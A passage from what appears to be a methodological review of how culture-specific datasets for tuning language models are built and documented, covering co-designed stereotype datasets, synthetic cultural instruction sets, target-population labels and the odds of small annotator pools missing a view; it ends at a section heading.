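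Outsiders would have trouble guessing some of the new material. In Ghana, professions were the third most common subject after ethnicity and gender, with stereotypes that police officers are corrupt, politicians lie and nurses are unprofessional. Across the dataset, 128 stereotypes mention witchcraft, black magic or something similar, mostly about ethnic groups such as the Ewe in Ghana and the Kisii and Kamba in Kenya.

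The participants' wording is less well preserved than their ideas. Except in Swahili, the interviewers wrote the answers down in English, because many of them spoke the local language fluently but couldn't write it well, and ordinary keyboards lack some of the necessary characters. Professional linguists then translated the English back into the local language. About 70% of the non-English entries were produced this way. The interviewers noticed that English often made a stereotype sound less offensive. A Twi sentence in SAFARI is therefore a linguist's translation of an interviewer's English summary, and it may be milder than what the person said on the phone. Verma and colleagues disclose this, which is valuable because anyone studying insults in Twi would otherwise misread the data.

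HESEIA contains stereotypes tied to school subjects, such as "Poor people pollute more" from a biology class and a claim that cuarteto, a music style from Córdoba, is for uneducated people. Many sentences combine several attributes, such as one asking how someone poor and from Venezuela has never been to jail. For nearly every type of bias, more than half of the sentences involve at least one other type.

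Ivetta and colleagues tested four language models on these sentences. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, failed to recognise a stereotype in 52.8% of them, compared with 32.9% of those in the Spanish part of Multilingual CrowS-Pairs, an earlier dataset. The other three models also had their highest failure rates on HESEIA. The team concludes that the dataset contains less familiar forms of bias.

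This is plausible, but a minimal pair also contains sentences few people would call stereotypes. A model that detects no stereotype in the claim that a teacher from Buenos Aires is rich may well be right, since the joke in Argentina would be that the teacher is poor. The models' failure rate on HESEIA could therefore be higher partly because the dataset includes contrasting versions of the same sentence. The comparison also doesn't isolate co-design, because the datasets differ in their countries, subjects and writers. A cleaner test would be to pay people in Córdoba to write sentences about the same school subjects without taking the course or designing lessons. If their sentences were just as unfamiliar to the models, local knowledge rather than co-design would explain the result.

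### Using such data to tune a model

HESEIA and SAFARI were both used for evaluation, and neither team tuned a model on its data. With SAFARI, for example, Verma and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro endorsed 36.2% of the Kenyan stereotypes in English. They suggest that others could use SAFARI to reduce bias in models, but they did not try this themselves. Published cases of tuning on clearly co-designed data are hard to find, so there is very little direct evidence that co-design leads to better-tuned models.

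A list of stereotypes also contains no good answers, which is a practical obstacle to tuning a model with it. Suppose a team wants to use the sentence about poor people and pollution. It could train the model to refuse to discuss the claim, to give figures on emissions by income or to ask why the user believes it. The tuning team would be choosing the response to a harm that the teachers and students in Córdoba had identified. The paper could then say that the community helped to choose the problems, but it shouldn't say that the community designed the model's behaviour.

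Palm avoids this obstacle because it includes answers. Its 13,559 training examples are meant for tuning, but Alwajih and colleagues used only the test portion, to evaluate existing models. Aya comes closest to a working example. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a multilingual model tuned on data that included the volunteers' 204,000 pairs of requests and answers. But the researchers had to leave out Wolof, which the volunteers had managed to add to the dataset. Contributors who influence a dataset are therefore not guaranteed any influence over a model tuned on it. A tuning paper should report which contributions it left out, who made that decision and whether anyone told the contributors.

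### Who has the time to take part?

A sceptic could object that much of this participation is nominal. A team can fix the topics, format and scoring, ask a few local people to adjust the wording, and call the result co-designed. The people who gain influence also tend to be educated, well connected and able to give up their time.

The projects' own figures support the second complaint. Every member of the Palm team has at least a bachelor's degree. About 68% of Aya's registered users were men, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. HESEIA's teachers needed free Saturdays and their school's permission, and Ivetta and colleagues acknowledge that teachers already interested in technology may have been overrepresented. Schools without computers could do the activity on paper, but the team did not collect data from classes that did. SAFARI's quotas help, but it probably missed people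 in remote areas without a phone or a reliable connection.

A dataset's total number of contributors can hide how few people worked on a particular language. Aya's figure of 2,997 contributors is a count of registered users, but at most about 1,600 people wrote or edited the released data. That data covers 65 languages with an average of 24.75 annotators each, and anyone who worked in several languages is counted more than once. Zulu and Sindhi each had a single volunteer who did all the writing and editing, so anyone who tunes a model on the Zulu portion is tuning it on one person's idea of a good answer.

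Palm's coverage needs the same scrutiny. The team had local members for 15 countries and chose two annotators from neighbouring countries for each of the other seven, which account for only about 5% of the data. "Neighbouring" must be a loose description for the Comoros, since the nearest Arab country, Somalia, had no local member either. Alwajih and colleagues list the seven countries and warn that the data for them may lack depth. A paper that claims to cover all 22 countries with a model tuned on Palm should repeat that warning.

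Broad representation and real influence are hard to combine, because influence takes time. HESEIA's teachers spent 36 hours in class, and few people outside a profession with a stake in the subject would do that. SAFARI's interviews took no more than 15 minutes, so the team could recruit people by quota, but that was too short for participants to help redesign the study. A project could have a small local group choose the categories and rules, then pay a broader sample to supply examples and object to any category that seems wrong. The small group would still be unrepresentative, but the broader sample would have a chance to correct its choices.

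Better documentation lets readers judge whether the sceptic is right about a particular project, though it can't make a group of volunteers more representative. It should cover decisions, disagreements, pay, authorship and control over reuse. A general statement that contributors "were involved at every stage" helps little, because almost any project could make it. Cases where contributors changed or blocked something the organisers wanted are much better evidence of involvement. The revised consent form in HESEIA is a modest example.

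Disagreements are informative only if the record includes how they ended. Singh and colleagues write that Aya's contributors objected to some of the coordinators' assumptions about which varieties were separate languages and which were dialects. This is promising, because people with no influence seldom bother to argue. But they don't report in the main text which side prevailed, which would have shown how much power the contributors had.

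Dataset documentation should include what contributors received, as well as whether they were paid. HESEIA's teachers received no money, but they got a course that cost about 300 dollars per person to run, and they spent at most two hours writing sentences. Most people would probably consider that fair. SAFARI's interviewees earned more than the local minimum wage, though the paper doesn't give the amount. Aya's volunteers worked for recognition and small gifts, but the organisers could not send the gifts to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost 294 dollars.

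Palm is exemplary in crediting people as authors, but a list of 44 names doesn't show who made the decisions. Control over reuse matters most for tuning. Singh and colleagues released Aya under a licence that allows commercial use, so a volunteer who wrote down a grandparent's stories can't prevent a company from training a product on them. The volunteers may have wanted this, since many hoped to bring their languages into new technology. A record of what they agreed to would show whether they accepted commercial use.

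### Fields for a co-designed dataset

The fields for a preference dataset still apply to everyone who rates or writes an answer. A co-designed dataset also needs these fields, preferably filled in from notes the team keeps during the project.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who started the project, who funded it, and what they had fixed before contributors joined | HESEIA's bias types came from an earlier dataset |
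| Roles | Number of people who supplied, checked and decided, counting active contributors for each group or language | One active annotator for Sindhi in Aya |
| Access | How people joined, and what kept others out | Saturday classes and school permission in HESEIA |
| Decisions | For topics, categories, format and answer rules: who proposed them, who could reject them, and what changed | Palm's guidelines changed after a pilot |
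| Limits on content | Quotas, scoring rules and excluded subjects, with the person or group that set them | At most three stereotypes per group from each SAFARI interviewee |
| Disagreements | What people disputed, how the dispute ended, and what remains open | Languages and dialects in Aya |
| Wording | Whose words the entries contain, and every translation or edit on the way | SAFARI's route through English |
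| Pay and credit | Hours, amounts, other benefits, and who became an author | All 44 annotators are authors of Palm |
| Reuse | What contributors agreed to, whether they can withdraw, and who may approve new uses | Users of HESEIA's software could delete their entries |
| Tuning | Who wrote or chose the desired answers, and which contributions the tuning team left out | Wolof in the Aya model |

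## What should be reported about large sets of culture-specific instructions?

Palm's contributors took a year to write roughly 17,000 instruction pairs, so a team that wants hundreds of thousands usually has language models write most of them. The team starts with seed material such as a survey, a forum or a collection of web pages. A teacher model turns this material into examples, automatic filters discard some of them, and sometimes people check a sample. Human judgment shapes every step, but it often comes from people who never knew they were contributing to a model.

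The chain of data sources can differ greatly between projects. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), an early example, reworded 50 questions from the World Values Survey and tuned models for nine cultures on the answers. *CultureInstruct* (Pham, Li and colleagues, 2025) produced a much larger set by turning English web documents into 430,000 instructions covering 183 countries. *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025) built a small model for Egyptians and Moroccans, partly from texts that a larger model wrote in the voices of survey respondents.

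| Step | CultureLLM | CultureInstruct | NileChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 50 survey questions with averaged answers | 214,000 English web documents | Survey respondents, news, Wikipedia, web searches, television phrases |
| Teacher model | GPT-4 rewords the questions | Bonito, tuned on examples from GPT-4o, writes questions and answers | Command R+ writes stories, essays, conversations and instructions |
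| Filters | Similarity of meaning | Keywords, similarity to earlier datasets, near-duplicates | Repetition, plus a measurement of how dialectal the texts are |
| Human check | 50 people compare 100 pairs of sentences | Five students judge 234 instructions | None described for the generated texts |

### Whose views are in the seed?

CultureLLM's seed data comes most clearly from humans, because people in each country answered the survey. But the method reduces their responses to one answer per culture. The "Arabic" answer to each question is an average for Jordan and Iraq, and the "Spanish" answer is an average for Mexico and Argentina, without Spain. The Arabic model learned to answer "Strongly agree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, and the English model learned to answer "Disagree".

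An average can also be an answer that nobody gave. Suppose half the respondents strongly agree with a statement, coded as 1, and half strongly disagree, coded as 4. The average is 2.5, which falls between "agree" and "disagree", so the training example has to use one or the other. A paper that uses survey answers should report how divided the respondents were and how the team combined their answers into one.

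Pham and colleagues started with 2.5 billion documents from Dolma, a public collection of English text, and kept about one in 12,000. A document first had to contain at least three entries from keyword lists, which include "tradition", "folklore" and "etiquette". Someone describing her sister's wedding in Lagos may use none of these words, but a travel guide to Nigerian weddings probably uses several. So the rule seems likely to favour people explaining a culture to outsiders over people living in it.

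The team then kept the documents that most resembled ten earlier datasets, several of them about morals and social norms in general. The creators of those datasets helped decide what counted as cultural, so a paper should name them too. The filtering reduced coverage of everyday life the most. "Social Life" makes up only 4.35% of CultureInstruct, and Pham and colleagues explain that such material is hard to find in public web collections.

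English sources are common in this work. *CRAFT* (2024), an earlier project that mined web text for instructions about three regions, also used only English, and it acknowledges that many cultural concepts are tied to their own languages. Practical limits also affect how researchers define a culture. *CulturePark* (2024) uses language as the boundary between cultures and mentions finding no benchmarks for Moroccan or Jordanian culture.

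El Mekki and colleagues made 1,200 short character descriptions, or personas, from the survey answers of Egyptians and Moroccans. One describes "Hatem", a 29-year-old unskilled labourer in rural Egypt with no formal education, who prays several times a day and rates his satisfaction with life at 3 out of 10. These details are far more specific than a country label. But the team generated about 2.25 million texts for the two countries, so if it used the personas evenly, each respondent's answers were used to generate nearly 1,900 texts that the respondent has never seen.

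### What does the teacher model add?

The teacher contributes least in CultureLLM, where GPT-4 changes the questions and leaves the answers alone. Each question yields five sentence templates with two versions each, which makes 500 new examples in total. To check that a new version means the same as the original, the method converts both sentences into lists of numbers, $z$ and $z'$, and requires that

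$$\cos(z,z')=\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}>0.8$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a change that any fluent speaker would notice can still pass this test. One survey question asks whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. Li and colleagues give a rewording about a goal to "bring vanity to my parents" as equivalent, so the model learns the respondents' answer about pride as their answer about vanity.

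In CultureInstruct, the teacher model, GPT-4o, determines which questions are asked. It wrote 15,400 examples from 2,200 documents, and the team used them to tune Bonito, an open model that generates a question and an answer from a document. Many answers stay close to the source. For example, from a passage on Vietnamese food, Bonito generates a question about the characteristic flavours and copies the list as the answer.

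A published example about Malaysia asks for a common greeting during Hari Raya Aidilfitri, the festival at the end of Ramadan. The options include "Selamat Hari Raya" and "Salam Aidilfitri", but the answer key accepts only "Salam Aidilfitri". Malaysians use both, and "Selamat Hari Raya" is the standard greeting, so a model tuned on this item learns to treat the standard greeting as wrong.

Command R+, the teacher behind NileChat, contributes much more. It is told to act as a given persona and write, for example, a blog post about a local topic that reflects the persona's values. The survey shows that work and religion matter greatly to the man called Hatem, but not what he would write about a national dish. Command R+ supplies the rest, drawing on the people who wrote its training text and those who rated its answers when the company Cohere tuned it. El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that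 the resulting texts lack subtle nuance, humour and sarcasm.

Command R+ generated the instruction pairs from web pages that the team found by searching for thousands of Egyptian and Moroccan concepts. The Moroccan prompt describes the model as an expert in Moroccan culture and tells it to return nothing if a page has nothing relevant to that culture. A Canadian company's model therefore determines what counts as relevant to Moroccan culture. Readers can at least see this because El Mekki and colleagues published their prompts, as every paper of this kind should.

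Some methods need no outside source for the answers. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) generate questions on cultural topics, have the model answer them with and without a cultural role, and compare the two sets of answers. This may bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can't correct a stereotype that appears in both sets, because nobody from the culture supplies an answer.

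### Who checks the results?

The 50 people who checked CultureLLM had mostly studied English and were well qualified for their task, which was to score how closely each new sentence matched the original. The average score was 4.6 out of 5. This doesn't measure whether the answers suit Jordanians or Turks, and the participants didn't have to know anything about either group.

Pham and colleagues used a Llama model as the main judge of quality, and it rated 87% of the instructions "Excellent". Five graduate students, paid $20 an hour, then judged 234 instructions by the same criteria. Their majority verdict matched the model's on 166 (71%). In three of the five published disagreements, the model had overlooked invented or missing content, and in the other two the researchers agreed with the model. Pham and colleagues don't give the students' countries or languages.

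The dataset covers 183 countries, so a sample of 234 instructions has little more than one per country. The team balanced the sample by type of task, which makes sense for testing an automatic judge. To support a claim about cultural accuracy, the sample would have to be balanced by country, and the judges would have to know those countries. Otherwise mistakes like the Malaysian greeting will go unnoticed, because they can't be detected from the wording alone.

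El Mekki and colleagues relied on automatic measures. A filter for repeated phrases removed 4% of the generated data. Another tool scored how dialectal the texts were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cultural texts averaged 0.84 for Egyptian and 0.72 for Moroccan Arabic. These scores can't replace review by Moroccan readers, because a text can sound Moroccan and still describe a wedding custom incorrectly.

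A paper should report what human checkers were asked and what happened to the items they rejected. If a team finds errors in 10% of a sample but removes only those items, about 10% of the remaining data is still wrong.

### When the training data and the test share a source

Teams sometimes build a test from the same material as their training data, which can make gains on the test hard to interpret. NileChat's test of values uses questions from the World Values Survey, which also supplied the personas. The model improved on its starting point in 11 of 13 areas for each country. This is evidence that the model picked up the survey answers through the personas and invented blog posts, but weaker evidence that it would fit Moroccan views on a matter the survey doesn't cover.

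A model gets the best possible score by always choosing the majority answer, because its score on each question is the share of respondents who chose the same option. If 60% of Egyptians choose one answer and 40% choose another, the model gets 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

Pham and colleagues removed every training example that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or closely resembled one, which deals with copying. But they also trained on several public datasets, including the training portion of CANDLE, a collection of cultural common sense, and then tested on CANDLE. Part of the gain there may come from practice with CANDLE's style and sources. Their results on CulturalBench, a harder test whose training data they didn't add, are more convincing. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.6% to 67.5% on that test.

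NileChat was also tested more independently, on the Egyptian and Moroccan questions from Palm, which Arab contributors wrote. It scored 5.72 and 5.86 out of 10, compared with 2.86 and 2.31 for an untuned model of the same size. Gemma 3, a slightly larger Google model without this local training, scored 7.61 on the Egyptian questions and 5.42 on the Moroccan ones. A larger Gemma model graded the answers and may have favored Gemma 3's. Even so, comparing NileChat only with the model it started from would have overstated the benefit of the Egyptian data.

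### How much culture is in ordinary training data?

One reason to build these sets is that the usual data for tuning a model contains little about culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from popular datasets by cultural content, subject, task, language and location.

| Dataset | Use in training | Share with cultural content |
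|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining, the first and largest stage | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in step-by-step reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by volunteers | 68.0% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline from stage to stage, but the overall cultural share rises between instruction and preference tuning. The mix of subjects explains most of this rise. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged instruction set but only 4% of the preference set. Without mathematics, the cultural share of both sets is between 18% and 19%. The share falls from 49% to 36% within the humanities and from 39% to 32% within the social sciences. "Funnel" is a fair description of the drop after pretraining, but it fits the later steps less well.

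The size of that first drop is uncertain too. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from the pretraining set but only the users' side of the tuning sets, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. A request for a wedding speech might get no cultural tag, although a good answer depends heavily on the culture. They also sampled equal numbers of documents from each language except English, so the 65% does not describe the data in an ordinary training run. Human annotators often disagreed about the tags as well, with Krippendorff's alpha for cultural content ranging from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language.

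The location tags are more reliable but easy to misread, because they record where the content is set. A traveller's question about how to approach friendly Americans has the tag "USA", though the traveller is from elsewhere. A request to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese counts as cultural and has the tag "Brazil". CultureInstruct's total of 183 countries also counts where content is set, so it doesn't show how many people in those countries wrote anything in the dataset.

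India is the most common location in both the pretraining and instruction sets. Equal sampling by language probably contributes to its lead in pretraining, since India has many written languages. A large amount of text about India does not guarantee that a model fits Indian users.

Picking out the cultural items from an ordinary dataset doesn't help much either. When Sahu and colleagues tuned a small multilingual model on those items, its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on a test of social norms and fell by 5 points in mathematics. In another experiment, they kept all the data and attached the tags to each item during training. Compared with training on the same data without tags, this improved the result on social norms by 8 points but lowered the result on a test of everyday cultural knowledge by 1 point. The tags also covered subject, task and language, so the cultural tags may not account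 for all of the improvement. Still, the result gives teams a practical reason, besides helping readers, to keep information about each item.

The cultural set can also be a small part of a tuning mix. El Mekki and colleagues used about 2.6 million instructions, of which 132,587 (5%) were cultural and over a third were machine translations of general-purpose sets. A paper should publish the whole mix, as theirs did, because readers may otherwise assume that a "culturally aware" model learned mainly from cultural data.

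### Can a dataset take the credit?

A dataset that helps one model may harm another. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, studied 9 to 13 tuning datasets for each of three languages: Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. They measured features such as variety of vocabulary and similarity between examples, and combined these into three summary scores per language. They then tuned three models on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each score from selected datasets, usually about 2,000 at a time, and compared the results with those of the same models tuned on random examples from the same dataset.

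One selection from CIDAR, an Arabic instruction set made to be culturally relevant, improved a DeepSeek model by 0.117 over random examples but made a Llama model 0.112 worse. A selection from the Chinese set COIG-PC improved Llama by 0.244 but made Mistral 0.109 worse. These figures are averages across tests, expressed as fractions of each test's observed score range. The examples in each comparison had the same writers, so the writers' identity can't explain why one model improved and the other got worse.

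These are extreme cases, since Masoud and colleagues report the largest gain and the largest loss from 30 such comparisons per model in each language. Some of the swings are probably due to chance, especially for Chinese, where the selections were smaller. Because there were so few datasets, Masoud and colleagues treat their correlations between dataset features and test scores as descriptive. The safest lesson is that a result from one model isn't enough to call a dataset good for Arabic culture. A paper should test at least two model families, repeat the tuning with different random samples, and compare the dataset with another of the same size.

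The gains from CultureInstruct were similarly uneven. On CANDLE, it raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.2 points and that of a similarly sized Gemma model by 0.2.

Pham and colleagues report, as their headline result, that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on CultureInstruct beat GPT-4o by an average of 13.07%. This is the mean of seven relative differences: one for CANDLE, one for CulturalBench and five for regions in a test of etiquette. By the same calculation, the untuned Qwen model was already 8.2% ahead, mostly because GPT-4o did badly on etiquette in India and East Asia. Tuning on the dataset therefore added about 5 of the 13 points. Such a paper should first compare the tuned and untuned versions of a model, then compare the tuned model with other companies' models.

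### Cost, coverage and a traceable source

The main arguments for synthetic data are that it is cheap and can cover more communities. Tuning a CultureLLM model cost about $6. At $20 an hour and ten minutes each, paying people to write 430,000 instructions with answers would cost over $1.4 million. Few research groups could pay that, and the communities with the least text online often have the fewest funded researchers. Synthetic data can also improve results on tests written by people, as NileChat's scores on Palm suggest. Human writing doesn't guarantee first-hand knowledge, since Palm's contributors were told to consult sources such as Wikipedia.

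However, these sets cover less than one would expect from their size. A teacher model can only write well in languages it has learned, and El Mekki and colleagues expect their method to work poorly for Berber, which millions of Moroccans speak. Translation can produce a lot of text in a language without adding anything from its speakers.

Research on Indian models supports this doubt. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian languages with global ones, using national surveys, questions with culturally verified answers and a study with human participants. The Indian models fitted Indian values and practices no better than the global models, and sometimes worse. Adjusting the prompts helped little. The paper concludes that small or translated local datasets can't overcome the Western bias of web-scale pretraining, and recommends using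 untranslated regional text. This interpretation is reasonable, but the models also differ in size, age and original training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of translation. It is still strong evidence against assuming that a model fits a country's values and practices because it was built for the country's language.

The more lasting problem with synthetic data is that readers can't trace an answer to a person. If a Palm answer about a Moroccan custom looks wrong, somebody can ask the contributor where it came from. The team can regenerate an answer that Command R+ wrote, but there is no contributor to ask about the experience behind it. People in the community also have no obvious moment to object. When one teacher model writes for many countries, the same misunderstanding can spread through thousands of items.

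Much of this loss is avoidable. At some point, each of these pipelines had the web page, survey respondent or search term behind an item. A team can record that source with the item, along with the teacher's version and prompt. If a Malaysian reader then reports the mistake about the greeting, the team can find every other instruction from the same page. The record doesn't reveal who wrote the page, but others can use it to start looking for the writer.

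Checking is also much cheaper than writing. If three people from each of ten countries judge 100 instructions about their own country, spending two minutes on each, the work takes 100 hours and costs $2,000 at the same wage. If they find errors in 10% of a country's sample, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 16%, which is precise enough to separate a usable set from a bad one. A team with the computing budget for hundreds of thousands of instructions can normally afford this check. Generating the texts for NileChat, for example, took four high-end processors 1,096 hours.

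### Fields for an instruction set

The fields for preference data also apply to any examples that people wrote or rated. For the other examples, a team can record most of the following automatically while the pipeline runs.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Source, language, date, and what is known about the people behind it | Survey answers from Egypt and Morocco in NileChat |
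| Selection | Keywords, search terms and earlier datasets that decided what to keep, with the number of items left after each step | From 2.5 billion documents to 214,000 in CultureInstruct |
| Reduction | How the team turned many people's answers into one, and how divided they were | The average for Jordan and Iraq in CultureLLM |
| Teacher | Name and version, full prompts, and whether it rewords, extracts or invents | El Mekki and colleagues print their prompts |
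| Composition | Number of items that people wrote, models generated or a system translated, by country and language | 5% cultural instructions in NileChat's mix |
| Filters | Rule, threshold and share removed, with any model that acted as judge | A similarity threshold of 0.8 in CultureLLM |
| Human check | Who the checkers were, which countries they know, what they judged, the error rate by country, and what the team did about errors | Five graduate students and 234 items for CultureInstruct |
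| Overlap with tests | Any survey, dataset or web source that supplied both training and test material | CANDLE in CultureInstruct |
| Evidence of benefit | Scores before and after tuning for at least two model families, and for an equally large alternative set | Random examples from the same dataset in Masoud and colleagues |
| Item record | Link from each item to its source, teacher, prompt and any later edits | The web page behind the Malaysian greeting |

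## How should a paper name its target population?

A team can document every annotator and still not make clear whom the model is for. Titles and abstracts usually name the population with an adjective such as "Arabic" or "Danish", which could refer to the speakers of a language, the citizens of a country or everyone who follows certain customs. *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions, using "Bangla" for the language, "Bengali" for the ethnolinguistic group and "Bangladeshi" for the nationality. Many Bengalis live in India, so a model could fit one of these groups and not the others.

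### Four groups under one name

A culture-tuning project involves four groups of people, which papers often fail to distinguish. The target population is the people the model is meant to fit. The reachable population is everyone the team could have recruited, given where it advertised, which language it used and what it paid. The annotator pool is the people who took part. The test judges are the people whose answers or judgments determine whether the tuned model has improved.

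The invented set of taarof preferences described earlier has twelve raters, recruited through a university in Tehran and a newspaper in Tabriz. Suppose the five people who wrote the test and grade the model's answers are Iranian graduate students in Toronto.

| Group | In the example | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Everyone living in Iran | Nobody |
| Reachable population | People who saw the notice in either place, read Persian and had time | Most villagers and most people in other cities |
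| Annotator pool | Twelve raters | Also everyone over 60 |
| Test judges | Five graduate students in Toronto | Everyone who still lives in Iran |

A paper could truthfully call each of these groups "Iranians". A good test score would show that a model trained on the twelve raters' choices gives answers that five students in Toronto like. That is decent evidence about educated people from cities but hardly any about a 70-year-old farmer near Mashhad. If the score were bad, readers couldn't tell whether the training had failed or the students wanted different answers than the people in Tabriz did. Hiring 100 more raters through the same university and newspaper would enlarge the annotator pool without including people like the farmer.

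Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, separate the first three groups unusually well. They recruited more than 700 people for a dataset on values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each. They accepted people whose nationality, ethnicity, place and length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity together indicated a lasting connection to the community. This target is narrower than "South Koreans", because someone with a Korean passport who grew up in Brazil might not qualify.

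The team then recruited across age, gender, region and ethnicity, and adapted the categories to each place, considering regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore, for example. It used population statistics as a guide but does not claim to match national distributions exactly. More papers should be explicit about this limit.

Yao and colleagues also found that estimates of a community's values changed when they restricted the sample to certain subgroups. A smaller sample will change an estimate somewhat by chance, so the size of the change matters more than whether there was one.

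The choice of questions also narrows the target population. Participants answered a question only if they had rated it at least 4 for importance in their culture, for plausibility and for how much their culture would differ from others on it. Singaporeans' answers, for example, therefore concern matters on which they believe Singaporeans are distinctive. A model tuned on those answers might exaggerate how different Singaporeans are.

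### What is wrong with countries and languages?

Most researchers define their target by place or language. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, reviewed 105 datasets for testing whether models fit a culture. Region helps to define the group in 80 of them and language in 61, compared with eight for religion and seven for ethnicity. (The abstract gives 37.9% for region, but that is region's share of all 211 labels the reviewers assigned. As a share of the datasets it is 76%.)

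*Cultural Authenticity* (2026), a study of what people in nine countries consider important in their culture, groups respondents by country because this has been the norm in the field. But its survey asked people about "your culture" without specifying national culture. A respondent in Chennai may well have described Tamil culture, and the analysis would count the answer as Indian.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, point out that nations are political units containing a good deal of cultural variety, and that a language's name usually refers to its standard variety. They surveyed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, and 28% listed as a limitation that their proxy was too coarse to capture differences within a group. Acknowledging this limitation does little good if the paper's title still describes the model as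 being for the whole nation.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe one benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another that treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. They also object to treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole group. Their summary table marks this problem for 16 of its 21 entries and the use of nations as cultures for only six. They picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the sample is representative, but the counts suggest that replacing "Thailand" with a better label would not fix the more common problem.

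Some questions stop making sense when researchers reuse them for another country. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, describe how the creators of BLEnD, a benchmark covering 16 countries, reused questions by translating them and changing the country's name. One of the resulting questions is about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate the holiday.

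Wu and colleagues also classified 102 of the 105 datasets as focused on the majority. This classification mainly concerns scoring. They called a dataset majority-focused if its metric rewards agreement with one dominant or typical answer, and diversity-aware if it compares the model's answers with the full range of human answers. A dataset about a small minority could therefore count as majority-focused if it allows one right answer per question. The three exceptions all deal with emotions and values, where surveys provide the range of answers. For food, which Wu and colleagues use as an example, a Singaporean test with one right answer can easily miss what Malay and Indian Singaporeans eat. A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), sensibly concludes that a dataset can cover countries around the world and still miss the diversity within each one.

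### Why researchers keep using them

Countries have censuses, and large values surveys report by country, so a team can set quotas for Japan and compare its sample with official figures. It can't do that for "people who follow Japanese customs". Even AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that surveys let researchers compare many populations and models. They would keep the nation as one layer among several, partly because regulators need it. Bagheri Nezhad calls proxies unavoidable to some extent and suggests reading them as "partial windows".

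Country is also informative, at least for some questions. Yao and colleagues found that one community's values were a poor substitute for another's, even among four Asian countries. The Community Alignment study found similar preferences across countries, but it used everyday requests, while Yao and colleagues looked for culturally sensitive ones.

Dividing a country into ever smaller groups isn't practical either. Five regions, two genders, three age bands and three levels of education make 90 combinations, so even 150 participants would average fewer than two per combination. Branco and colleagues also object in principle. They consider a culture to be whatever a group regards as its own, whether the group is a nation, a town or a set of fans, and such a culture often cuts across class and education. People in Portugal love fado, the national song tradition, whatever their schooling. This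 is a fair warning against assuming that every demographic division is a cultural one. But fado is an example that favours their argument, and the polite way to address a waiter could depend on class far more than a taste for music does.

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing which differences matter by treating much of this work as localisation, the adaptation of a product to a particular market, because developers must then list their users and the product's purpose. For a health chatbot, they argue, users' medical literacy may be a more useful boundary than nationality.

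A team can still recruit by country and state its target population separately. "We recruited residents of Iran as a proxy for people who will use a hotel assistant in Persian" lets readers see which users the recruitment might have missed, such as Afghan guests who speak a related variety of the language. Readers can't identify such gaps from the phrase "aligned with Iranian culture" because it doesn't say who the intended users are.

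### How many people does it take to include a view?

Suppose that a share $p$ of a population holds some view, and that a team picks $n$ people at random. The probability that none of them holds it is

$$P(\text{view absent})=(1-p)^n$$

If 30% of a population holds a view ($p=0.3$), a pool of two people, like the first Chinese and Arabic pools of the CARE dataset, has a $0.7^2$, or 49%, chance of missing it. With five people, the chance falls to 17%.

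| Share of the population holding the view | Absent from 2 people | Absent from 5 | Absent from 10 | People needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

The $n$ in this formula is the number of people who judge each item, which is often much smaller than the pool of raters. If a team has 12 raters but shows each request to only three, a view held by 30% of people is missing from the judgments on about a third of the requests.

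A majority vote can still erase a view that someone in the pool holds. If 30% of the population holds a view, at least one of five random voters will hold it 83% of the time, but it will win only 16% of the time. With 51 voters, at least one is almost certain to hold it, but it will win well under 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes random selection, but recruited pools are rarely random. The chance of missing a view depends on how common it is among the people recruiters can reach. Suppose that 30% of Iranians share a view, most of them in villages, but only 5% of the students who see a recruitment notice do. A pool of five students will then miss it 77% of the time, compared with 17% for five randomly selected Iranians. Recruiting friends or classmates raises the chance of missing a view further because they tend to agree. In the extreme case where the second rater always thinks like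 the first, a pool of two misses a view held by 30% of people 70% of the time, the same as a pool of one.

A small pool can do better than the formula suggests if the team recruits people from groups that chance would probably leave out. Asking raters what is customary instead of what they prefer can also help, since a person may know a custom without following it. Neither method helps with views that the team hasn't thought of and the raters haven't met.

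### Six annotators in Bangladesh

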